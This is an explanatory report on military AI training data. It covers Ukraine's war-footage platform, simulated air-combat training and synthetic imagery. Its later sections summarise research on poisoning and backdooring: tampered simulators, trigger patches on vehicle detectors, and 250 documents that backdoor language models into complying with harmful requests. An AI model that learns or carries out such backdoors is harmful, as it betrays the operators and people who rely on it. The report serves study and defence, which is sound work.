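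Britain offers Ukraine the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies. The two governments' *Joint Declaration of Intent*, published by the UK government, is not legally binding, but it promises respect for each side's sovereignty over its data, along with safeguards on data, intellectual property and exports. It also allows the two countries, if both agree, to share the results of their work with other allies, so a model trained on Ukrainian footage could reach countries that never received the footage.

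The partners have been vague about what they will build. The British defence ministry wants proposals for systems that keep working when communications fail or satellite navigation is unavailable. In *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026), a defence source said Britain was considering the data for decision support as well as for identifying targets. Danish officials plan models that Danish and Ukrainian forces can both use. According to the Danish newspaper report *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (B.T., 2026), their press release left out which tasks the models would perform and when they would be ready.

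### How partners train on images they cannot copy

Developers using Avengers Labs train their models on a secure platform instead of downloading the dataset as they normally would. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit the code that trains and checks their model to the platform, but "cannot copy or extract the data itself".

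CEPA reports that companies receive controlled access to data tailored to their needs, while the government keeps the full database. Suppose a British company wants its drone to recognise Russian trucks in infrared video. It would write the training program at home and send it to the platform, which would run it on suitable frames. The company could then measure the model's errors there, change the program and run it again.

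Livingstone reports that the ministry also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting. Myronenko says that the platform follows NIST's guidelines and that major firms audit it every year. UNITED24 Media concedes that this does not rule out a breach.

Blocking downloads protects the images better than it protects the information in them. *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) says that Denmark can train its own models on the platform and use the results to develop defence products. Because those models depend on the images, attacks that infer or reconstruct training data from a finished model could in principle recover some of what the platform withholds. A developer who writes the training code can also partly control what the weights retain. The risk therefore depends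 partly on whether the ministry inspects submitted code and tests models before they leave the platform, and Myronenko's account covers neither step.

The arrangement also makes errors harder for honest users to diagnose. When a detector misses a tank, its developer would normally look at the picture to see whether a net covered the tank or the label was wrong. A partner who gets only error scores cannot do this and has to rely on the ministry's staff to find the cause.

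### A private library of Ukrainian footage

Some of Ukraine's war footage is available outside the government's platform. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, the American start-up with NGA's largest labelling contract, added more than half a million hours of drone video from Ukraine to its training data library, Hubina reported in *Over half a million hours of drone footage*, citing the news site DefenseScoop. The company offers it to authorised users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries.

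Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said that the videos are labelled for categories such as airborne objects, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. Sampling half a million hours of video at one frame per second would give 1.8 billion frames. It is very unlikely that people have drawn boxes around the objects in all of them, so the labels probably describe whole clips or cover only some of the frames. A buyer would need to know which, because a detector cannot learn to locate trucks from clips that are labelled only as containing them. Kant also said that the footage includes "every weather condition, every terrain type". This cannot be literally true, because the footage comes from one country, which has no jungle.

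Kant would not say where the footage came from or which defence customers the company works with. A buyer who does not know the origin cannot easily check whether a unit had permission to release its video, whether the same clips appear in another dataset, or whether someone has altered them.

### What the United States, Russia and China can film

The United States has far more experience paying for data labels, through Project Maven and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, than filming a war against a major power. It can pay for better labels, but it cannot buy footage of Chinese forces at war. American collectors can photograph Chinese ships at sea or in port, but not ships that are burning, damaged or disguised for wartime. Euromaidan Press reports that Western developers also work with satellite images, footage of terrain and mock-up targets.

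Germany, Britain and Denmark all prepare mainly for a war with Russia, and the frames in Avengers Labs show the equipment they would face. This helps explain why European officials have been more interested in Ukraine's archive than American officials have.

Russia also films the war, but according to analysts interviewed by Euromaidan Press, it has trouble storing and organising the footage. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says that Russian forces relied heavily on Western servers, which made it hard to save the footage from every drone. They now need a cloud service, either domestic or from a partner, and a system like Delta. Samuel Bendett of the research organisation CNA describes Russia's existing systems as a "patchwork", mostly available to senior commanders. Ukraine's data is also scattered across units and databases, but less so, and its cloud storage is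 outside the country.

These judgements come from outside Russia and do not show that Russia cannot train useful models. It has developed the highly autonomous V2U drone and promoted the target recognition in its Lancet attack drones. A manufacturer with a few thousand well-chosen images may not need a national archive to train a useful model.

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no drone footage of its own forces in a large modern war. It can film its own exercises and photograph American and Taiwanese equipment in peacetime, much as the United States photographs Chinese ships. Russia could be another source. Euromaidan Press expects that Beijing would provide cloud storage if Moscow wanted it, in exchange for money or useful data. This bargain is plausible, but Euromaidan Press is guessing, not reporting that it has happened. Such a deal would give China footage of the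 Western weapons that Ukraine uses, though only in Ukrainian terrain.

### Why shared data is worth stealing

Pooling data gathers more examples of rare cases and means that companies don't each have to label the same data. "Jack" says that a central, secure database with controlled permissions makes development much more efficient. The ministry argues that a private company could hardly build a dataset of this size and quality.

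Each addition also makes the collection more attractive to Russia. "Walrus" calls security the main concern, because training images can contain highly sensitive information about where units operate, how they fight and how they choose targets. The labels could be as valuable to a thief as the pictures. If Russian intelligence obtained the dataset and found 50,000 labelled images of one air defence vehicle in summer but only 40 of it under a new type of net, it would know to try that net first, without having to attack any model. Changing the labels might do more harm than copying them, though it requires a different kind of access.

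Sharing data can also spread weaknesses. If more than 30 companies train detectors on the same 5 million frames, their products may all have trouble recognizing whatever those frames leave out. Attacks that transfer between models in laboratory studies might then work against drones from several manufacturers, and even several countries. No public evidence shows that this has happened. Separate datasets would reduce the risk, but they would certainly leave small manufacturers with worse models.

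The release delay creates a similar conflict. Old footage reveals less about current positions, but a model trained on it may miss tanks with the newest cages or improvised armour, as CEPA points out. A delay of a few days would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, but several months could reduce it much more.

Ukraine's rules are a compromise between these pressures. They let many developers train models on the collection while limiting the number of places from which someone could steal it. They protect the models less, because any drone that carries one can crash in enemy territory. Vetting a company's owners also offers little protection against a hacked laptop or a disloyal engineer.

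### Footage of people being killed

Much of this material shows attacks on people. According to Macaulay, Ukrainian drones recorded about 820,000 verified strikes in 2025, and roughly 240,000 of them killed or critically wounded enemy personnel. UNITED24 Media describes videos of a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone. Footage of such reactions is useful to developers because a weapon has to track people who are trying to escape it.

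One objection is that nobody in these videos agreed to become training data, and some of the people shown may be recognisable to their families or comrades. Ukraine answers that the data is anonymous and stays on a closed platform. That reduces the chance that a dying man's face ends up in a company's files. But Livingstone reports that the anonymisation and the delay are meant to protect troops who are still fighting, and hiding a unit's location would not necessarily hide a face. A closed platform also does not protect people in footage that circulates elsewhere.

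Others object to what the models will be used for. UNITED24 Media reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes automated targeting without human oversight. This objection is to a type of weapon and would apply equally to a model trained on artificial images. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at Oxford, warns in Macaulay's article that mishandling the chain of responsibility for autonomous strikes could have "catastrophic" results.

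The ministry replies that a human remains involved. Myronenko says the software detects a target and recommends an attack, but the operator decides. However, the most common intended uses listed in the ministry's announcement of Avengers Labs include an unmanned system that enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which might allow it to attack without asking anyone. The reply is therefore convincing for software that marks targets on a commander's screen, but much weaker for this kind of drone.

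Elena Davlikanova, who wrote the CEPA article, accepts that accountability and target verification raise profound concerns. She sees these concerns as a reason to write robust rules while armies field the technology, not to withhold the data. Real footage could even make weapons safer for people on the ground if its labels helped the weapons recognise someone who is wounded, surrendering or unarmed. The classes the ministry has listed are all targets, so it is unclear from the list whether the labels also mark people whom a weapon must not attack.

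Data from the war can also be used for purposes unrelated to it. One British pilot project combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables that act as sensors. According to the UK government, it will first be used to protect a defence site from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". People who accept the use of war data against an invading army may not accept its use against demonstrators at home, even though guarding a base is an ordinary military task and the project need not involve any video of soldiers.

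## Can simulation replace combat data?

Developers who cannot collect combat data can train models on artificial data instead. They can run thousands of mock dogfights in a simulator, or use graphics software to draw a tank from any angle and in any weather. Simulation already supplies most of the experience needed to train a model to manoeuvre, although developers still need real flights to find the simulator's errors. When a model is trained to recognise targets, artificial images work better as an addition to real ones than as a replacement.

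### Learning by trial and score

An object detector learns from labelled examples, but there is no good way to label manoeuvres, because nobody can identify the one correct stick position at each instant of a dogfight. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model, called an agent, learns from scores for its own actions.

Training repeats a short cycle. The simulator gives the agent the current state, such as the position, speed and angle of both aircraft. The agent responds with an action, such as a movement of the stick and throttle. The simulator calculates the new state, and a formula turns the result into a score, or reward. The training program then adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. In symbols, it searches for the weights that maximise the average value of

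*r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that Lockheed Martin built for a DARPA contest. In the contest, an aircraft did damage only when its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the attacker's nose. An agent that moves the controls at random almost never gets into that position, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The team therefore used a technique called reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for steps such as pointing towards the opponent, and penalties for flying too low. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, an account by the laboratory that built the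 contest's simulator, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that reward shaping tends to encourage behaviour the designers did not intend.

Even with shaped rewards, training takes many trials. A five-minute fight at 50 actions a second contains 15,000 decisions, and the final result does not show which of them mattered. The agent also has to fight many kinds of opponent from many starting positions. One of Lockheed's training runs consisted of tens of thousands of engagements. Some of its models took up to a month to reach their best performance on a cloud computer that could run 21 copies of the simulator at once. If a real flight allowed ten mock fights, 50,000 fights would take 5,000 flights, and crashes early in training would destroy real aircraft.

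DIGIT reports that the contest's winner, a small company called Heron Systems, used far more in training, over 4 billion simulations. That number probably refers to single decisions, because 4 billion fights of even one minute each would last about 7,600 years. At ten decisions a second, 4 billion decisions would take almost 13 years of continuous flying.

### The 2020 dogfights

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust in air combat. The programme's preliminary contest was the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) gave all eight teams the same simulator, built around an open-source model of how an F-16 flies. APL also supplied practice opponents, from a simple one that flew straight and level to the best, which had trained by self-play. In self-play, the newest agent fights stored copies of earlier ones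 and joins the collection once it wins often enough.

In the August 2020 final, Heron's agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. It then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

The conditions favoured the agents, which received the exact position and movement of both aircraft without sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues call this unrealistic, and an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event made the same point to Aviation Today (2020). According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision. The Washington Times (2024) reports that it had not been trained to follow pilots' safety rules. The 5–0 result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can find winning tactics for a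 given set of rules, but weak evidence about a real fight, where the pilot may not know exactly where the enemy is.

When Lockheed's team ran its agent in simulation on a different type of graphics chip, the agent's outputs changed by around 0.000001, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. These differences recurred 50 times a second and could turn a win into a loss, though they were much smaller than the differences between a real aircraft and its simulation. The team solved the problem by training its models on numbers with fewer decimal places.

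### What changed in real flight

In December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. The programme had planned to fly small drones first, but skipped that phase and saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The opponents and weapons in these first flights were simulated, and a safety pilot sat on board. DARPA's programme manager reported no major issues but noted "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

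Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes one difference in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots noticed that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. Shield AI says that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures. The simulator may have modelled the aircraft correctly and still produced the wrong behaviour because its scoring did not penalise a rushed approach enough.

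The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Over those flights it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to an official Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Much engineering therefore continued after the simulated training, though some of the changes may have been planned improvements or new functions rather than corrections of the simulator's errors. Engineers also switched algorithms on board in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, so they could try out alternatives quickly.

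In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, compared with 100 feet in the simulated contest. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. Part of the credit goes to a software layer that Johns Hopkins APL had built between the agents and the aircraft, which included training rules and safety protocols. Officials did not say who won, so the flights showed publicly that a trained agent can control a fighter safely at close range, but not that it fights better than a pilot.

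### Real sensors and combat drones in 2026

The tests were still far from combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

The Air Force has since filled the first of these gaps. In April 2026, agents on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. This type of sensor detects an aircraft's heat and measures its direction much more accurately than its distance, so the agents no longer had the perfect information that agents had in 2020. The number of completed intercepts does not show how often attempts succeeded, and a test target is easier to intercept than an enemy trying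 to escape.

Another project, Have Remy, trained agents to evade missiles to study the step from simulation to flight. Its members told Aerospace America that their method had handled that step. They did not judge the method by whether the agent avoided every missile, because escape was impossible in some scenarios. According to Lockheed Martin, engineers fed lessons from the flights back into the simulation and tested updates within hours (The Aviationist, 2026). A few real flights can improve thousands of simulated ones in this way.

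By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) plans to use several such aircraft to develop AI for fights beyond visual range, in which aircraft find each other by radar and fire missiles from far away. This is partly preparation for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in the second half of 2025, which tested the aircraft rather than learned combat tactics.

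Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (September 2026) describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI and long-range combat as the next step. That step will be harder to simulate because engineers can measure how an F-16 flies, but they have to estimate how an enemy's radar, missiles and jammers will perform and how its pilots will use them. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that studies of reinforcement learning for long-range air combat mostly cover one-on-one fights. James Valpiani, who was then managing DARPA's programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in war and how far people can trust it.

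### How developers make synthetic images

To train target recognition, developers need simulated images rather than simulated flights. The traditional method starts with a detailed 3D model of a vehicle. Software places the model in a virtual landscape, sets the camera and lighting, and renders an image. Because the vehicle's position is already stored in the software, it can also draw the bounding box, so nobody has to label the images by hand. A developer can cover thousands of combinations of angle, distance and season this way, including ones that no drone has filmed.

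A newer method uses diffusion models, which learn from existing pictures to turn random noise into a new picture step by step. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) applies such models to military objects for which few real images exist. Other recent work edits real pictures. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) cites one study that uses generative editing to help detect camouflaged vehicles and another that converts colour images into infrared ones. Conversion is limited because a colour photograph does not record whether a truck's engine is hot, so any engine heat shown in the infrared version is a guess.

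Artificial infrared images can also be too clean. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) presents 20,000 artificial thermal scenes for training detectors that look for drones from the ground. The scenes were made from sharp backgrounds but at lower resolution, because real thermal cameras often have low resolution. A detector trained only on these clean scenes would not learn to cope with noise, so the paper argues that training must include images distorted by noise from the sensor, sampling and image compression.

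### How much real data do synthetic images save?

A fair comparison of real and synthetic training data has to keep the total number of images constant, because a model may otherwise improve just from having more to train on. *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) sets out such a design, with sixteen training sets of equal size. Some contain 70, 50 or 30% real images, and others contain none. A set with 70% real images has 7,529 real and 3,227 synthetic ones. Each model then has to find mines in real images. This design can show how accuracy changes as synthetic images replace real ones.

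Much of the military research instead tests whether adding synthetic images to a small real collection helps. It usually does, according to the studies reviewed in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, and the gain depends on how realistic and varied the images are. The power law that links error to dataset size can be used to estimate roughly how much real data this gain saves. If the exponent *b* is 0.3 and synthetic images reduce a detector's error by a quarter, a developer with 1,000 real images would get the accuracy expected from 2,600. These figures are illustrative, and the saving will differ for each target and sensor.

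Replacing real images entirely has worked less well. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes two experiments with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Hennicke and colleagues found that models trained on its images did worse than comparable models trained on real ones, even after further adjustments. Geng and colleagues found that real images selected from Stable Diffusion's training data consistently produced better classifiers than images it generated.

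Geng's result is the more informative of the two, because it suggests that the generator added nothing useful to its training pictures. Neither experiment involved military vehicles, and generators have improved since. But even a better generator will have little information about the back of a new missile launcher if its training photographs show only the front. A 3D model can include the back if someone knows what it looks like.

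Synthetic images can also lose distinctions that matter. The real images in the landmine study had separate labels for metal and plastic mines, but the synthetic ones did not, so the researchers merged the labels to make the models comparable. In a war, synthetic images could leave out a new net, a homemade cage over a turret or a pattern of battle damage. Developers can simulate any of these once they think of it, but real footage shows what the enemy has actually built.

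### Errors and tampering in the simulator

Training on simulated data avoids some security risks. An enemy cannot corrupt simulated images by disguising its tanks, and the images do not reveal where a real unit was operating. Developers who rely on simulation also need fewer recordings from outside suppliers, who might have altered them.

In exchange, the simulator becomes a single point of failure. An attacker who corrupts a real dataset usually changes some of its examples, but an error in a simulator can affect every example it produces. All eight AlphaDogfight teams trained on APL's simulator, so a mistake or deliberate change in its model of the F-16 could have passed into every team's agent, and a test in the same simulator would not have revealed it. There is no sign that anyone tampered with that simulator.

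*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study partly funded by DARPA, tested deliberate tampering on robots. The researchers altered simulators so that agents trained in them acquired a backdoor. In the main tests, the simulator showed the agent a trigger in about 1% of training steps. If the agent did not respond with the action the attackers had chosen, the simulator replaced its next commands with random ones. This lowered the agent's score, so it learned to obey the trigger. The attackers did not need to see or change the rewards, so the attack can work even when users calculate these outside the simulator, as they often do.

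In three standard simulated control tasks, the trigger produced the chosen action in 92 to 98.5% of cases. Without the trigger, the agents scored between 6% worse and 11% better than clean ones, so an ordinary performance test would have given little sign of the attack. The trigger in these tasks was an artificial signal that a real enemy could not easily send. Rathbun and colleagues then used visual triggers with two real robots. One was supposed to cross an intersection without a collision, but accelerated and crashed when the trigger appeared. The other turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. The success rates for these two tasks, 92 and 93%, come from simulation, and the evidence from the physical robots is limited to demonstrations.

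Backdoor triggers may be less reliable outside the laboratory. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) explains that a robot often combines its camera with other sensors, and their readings change as it moves, so the same visual trigger can produce different overall inputs. The researchers therefore generated a family of triggers instead of a single pattern, and their attack worked better than earlier ones on a real mobile robot.

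Neither experiment involved a weapon or a military simulator. An air combat agent might be harder to attack. It may receive positions and speeds rather than a camera image, so the enemy would have to produce the trigger through something like an unusual manoeuvre. The attacker would also need access to the simulator, or to a component that its developers trust. The robot experiments make such an attack on combat drones credible, but they don't show how likely it is to work.

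Rathbun and colleagues know of no defence that applies directly. Some methods look for a backdoor by comparing an agent's inputs with clean training data, but a corrupted simulator provides no clean data. The tampering can also resemble domain randomisation, a common practice in which developers randomly vary simulated conditions so that an agent copes better with reality. The researchers recommend open-source or in-house simulators because developers can inspect the code, but they acknowledge that inspection can miss an attack.

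Flight tests offer limited protection against this kind of tampering. Pilots on the X-62A could notice that an agent closed in too fast, because it did so in ordinary mock fights. They would probably miss a backdoor unless someone happened to fly the manoeuvre that triggers it.

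## How much training data must an attacker corrupt?

Published estimates vary widely. In a Dutch test on pictures of military vehicles, researchers corrupted 30% of the training images and got the error they wanted in fewer than 40% of attempts. In an experiment on language models, 250 corrupted documents were enough, although they made up less than 0.0002% of the largest model's training text. Different poisoning methods explain part of this gap, and differences between images and text probably explain more.

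### False labels, true labels and backdoors

The simplest method is to attach false labels. Suppose an intruder relabels 300 of 1,000 tank pictures as "truck". Nothing in those 300 pictures sets them apart from the other 700, so the model learns that objects like these are usually tanks. It may become less confident but will still mostly give the right answer. To reverse the answer, the intruder would have to change roughly half of the tank labels. Rare objects require fewer changes. If the collection holds only 40 pictures of a new missile launcher, 25 false labels could be enough.

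In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters training images but leaves every label correct. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, calls this the more realistic scenario because the attacker needs access only to the raw images. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack from 2023, which puts a pattern in the background of training pictures, where there is no object to draw a box around. The model learns to associate the pattern with the absence of an object, and later overlooks an object that carries it. Clean-label changes generally have to be strong enough for the model to learn but subtle enough for people to miss.

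A backdoor can use false or true labels, but it always depends on a trigger. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write the attacker's aim as a training problem with false labels. Let *C* be the clean examples and *P* the poisoned ones. *T*(*x*) is the image *x* with the trigger added, and *η*(*y*) is the answer the attacker wants in place of the true label *y*. Training then searches for the weights *θ* that minimise

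Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*), *y*) + Σ<sub>*P*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*T*(*x*)), *η*(*y*))

The first sum is small when the model answers correctly on clean images, and the second is small when it gives the attacker's answer on images with the trigger. The victim's training program minimises the error over whatever examples it receives, so an attacker who can change only the data does not have to minimise these sums.

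The formula also shows why a backdoor might need fewer examples than plain false labels. With the 300 relabelled tanks, the two sums conflict because nothing in the pictures distinguishes the relabelled tanks from the others. A trigger removes most of this conflict, because the model can learn to label ordinary tanks "tank" and tanks with the trigger "truck", matching the training labels in both cases.

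*ODPure* (2026), a study of how to remove backdoors, describes three kinds of error that a trigger can cause in an object detector. The detector may draw the right box but give it the wrong label, draw no box, or draw a box where there is no object. An army could therefore disguise a tank, hide it, or fill an empty field with false targets.

### The Dutch test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues wanted to know whether such an attack works on military targets. Large public datasets of military vehicles are scarce, so they built a small dataset, MilCivVeh, from online material. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

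The researchers used a modified version of BadDet, a 2022 attack that adds a patch to a picture and changes the picture's labels to a class the attacker chooses, in this case "military truck". They blended the patch into the top-left corner of images 320 pixels wide and tried nine patch sizes from 10 to 50 pixels. They then trained two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, with different shares of poisoned images.

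To measure attack success, the researchers put the patch on every test image and counted how often the detector wrongly reported a military truck. They measured performance on clean images with the F1 score, which falls when a model misses objects or reports false ones. Without poisoning, YOLOv3 scored 94.2% and YOLOv10 94.9%. The ranges in the table cover the nine patch sizes.

| Detector | Share of images poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
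|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

The attack reached its highest success rate, 52.2%, on YOLOv3 with 40% of the images poisoned. But the model's score on clean images fell to 71.5%, a loss of more than 20 points that a developer would hardly overlook. With 30% of the images poisoned, success peaked at 28.9% on YOLOv3 and 39.4% on YOLOv10. The YOLOv10 figure looks like an outlier, since it came from the smallest patch and the other eight sizes gave between 17% and 24%. The original BadDet study reported higher success rates against YOLOv3 with the same share of images poisoned, 48.5% on COCO and 75.7% on VOC2007, two standard collections of everyday pictures.

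The researchers doubt that the patch caused all of these errors. Their poisoned models also mistook objects for military trucks in clean images, often at least as frequently as in patched ones. A working backdoor should produce the error mainly when the trigger is present. The models may have learned the false labels without linking them to the patch. With 40% of the images poisoned, such a model would have been trained on tanks labelled "truck" almost as often as "tank", and small differences between pictures could determine its answer. This would also explain why patch size had no clear effect. The team lowered the poisoning rate to 20% to separate the two causes, but then the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time.

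The success rates in the table are therefore an upper limit on what the backdoor achieved. A fairer measure would be the difference between the error rates with and without the patch. For many of these models, that difference must have been close to zero. The study is also limited because MilCivVeh is small and most of its pictures show vehicles from the ground rather than from the air. The researchers varied the patch size and the poisoning rate to find the best settings, but tested only this one kind of attack.

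### Finding the poisoned images

The same study presents AutoDetect, a method for finding poisoned images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal images tends to reconstruct unusual areas badly, and an artificial patch is usually one of those areas.

AutoDetect uses an autoencoder to rebuild each picture, compares the result with the original, and averages the error over small squares, normally 25 pixels wide. It then checks how extreme the worst square's error is compared with squares from images known to be clean, and flags the picture if the error is above a chosen limit, such as the 95th percentile. The autoencoder was trained only on COCO, and AutoDetect needed just 99 clean images from MilCivVeh to set the baseline for comparison, which is useful for an army that has few pictures it can trust.

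AUROC is the probability that a detection method rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on MilCivVeh, 0.965 on COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007. PAD, an older patch finder, scored 0.902 on MilCivVeh but only 0.633 on COCO. Four methods from factory inspection did little better than guessing on COCO, probably because they rely on pictures looking alike, as photographs of products on an assembly line do.

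AutoDetect is much weaker against small patches. On COCO, with its normal 25-pixel squares, it scored 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for patches of 10 pixels, which is hardly better than chance. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches can poison a model, yet at the 30% rate their highest success rates came from a 15-pixel patch on YOLOv3 and a 10-pixel patch on YOLOv10. AutoDetect would miss these most successful attacks if the patches caused the errors, and looking for patches is the wrong defence if false labels caused them.

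The test conditions also favoured the method, since half of the test images were poisoned. Suppose an attacker has corrupted 250 of 5 million frames, and AutoDetect flags 95% of poisoned frames and 5% of clean ones. It would flag about 237 poisoned frames and 250,000 clean ones. The owner could delete every flagged frame and lose only about 5% of the collection, but the clean frames lost would tend to be the most unusual ones, such as tanks under improvised cages, which matter most for training an object detector.

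### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment so far on poisoning language models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do, but kept the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500 regardless of model size.

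Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random fragments of words. The goal was to make a model write normally until it encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

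The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues conclude that large models are easier to poison, because a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to insert documents while the number needed hardly changes. Before their experiment, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

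Gibberish is easy to teach, and more complex behaviour may require more examples. In a related test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The researchers did not establish whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

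### Does the share or the number matter?

The Dutch and British results conflict less in absolute numbers than in percentages. Even if all of MilCivVeh had served as training data, 30% of it would be only about 440 images, not many more than 250. The percentage is high partly because the dataset is tiny. In a large collection, such as the 5 million frames in Ukraine's Avengers Labs, an attacker would have to corrupt 1.5 million frames if the attack depends on reaching a 30% share, but a few hundred might be enough if it depends on the absolute number.

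For language models, the evidence clearly favours the view that an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples, rather than a certain share of the training data. For object detectors, there are signs that a small number is not enough. BadDet poisoned 30% of the images in both VOC2007 and COCO. COCO has more than ten times as many images, so far more of them were poisoned, but the attack succeeded less often. This is weak evidence, because COCO also has more classes and more crowded scenes.

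Work from 2026 gives stronger reasons to think that detectors are difficult to poison through data alone. Dunnett and colleagues, at an Australian university and the national research agency CSIRO, re-examined earlier attacks and found that the usual success rate was misleading. They tested a version of BadDet that puts the trigger on the object itself. On COCO, detectors gave the attacker's false name to more than 99% of the marked objects, but they also gave the correct name to 45 to 76% of the objects, because a detector can draw two boxes around one object. An operator who saw a tank marked as both "truck" and "tank" would probably look again.

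Poisoning more images did not reliably eliminate double detections. Two of the four detectors still produced some even with every available image poisoned. In attacks meant to make objects disappear, higher poisoning rates improved results only modestly and seriously reduced ordinary accuracy.

The researchers therefore also let the attacker control the training program. They added a penalty to the loss whenever the model confidently recognised the true class of an object with the trigger. With this penalty and half of the images poisoned, the detectors missed 97 to 98% of the objects with the trigger on COCO. The researchers also trained models on digitally altered images of traffic signs and tested them on photographs of real signs carrying a blue square. The attack succeeded in 60 to 85% of cases, depending on the detector, compared with 93 to 98% on the digital images.

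Liu and colleagues found that the trigger's position can be another obstacle. They trained a detector with a patch always in the same corner of the picture. The attack worked 85% of the time with the patch in that corner, but only about 4% of the time on average when they moved it around the picture. The Dutch researchers had also used a fixed corner in their attack test. A crew that paints a trigger on a tank cannot choose where the tank will appear in the enemy's video.

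To get around this, Liu's team used an ordinary mug as the trigger. They photographed it from many angles and pasted it into training pictures at different sizes and positions, which made the backdoor far less dependent on position. But the attack required a very high poisoning rate, with 30% of the images altered to make the detector misname objects and 70% to make them disappear. COCO has about 118,000 training images, so that is roughly 35,000 and 83,000 pictures.

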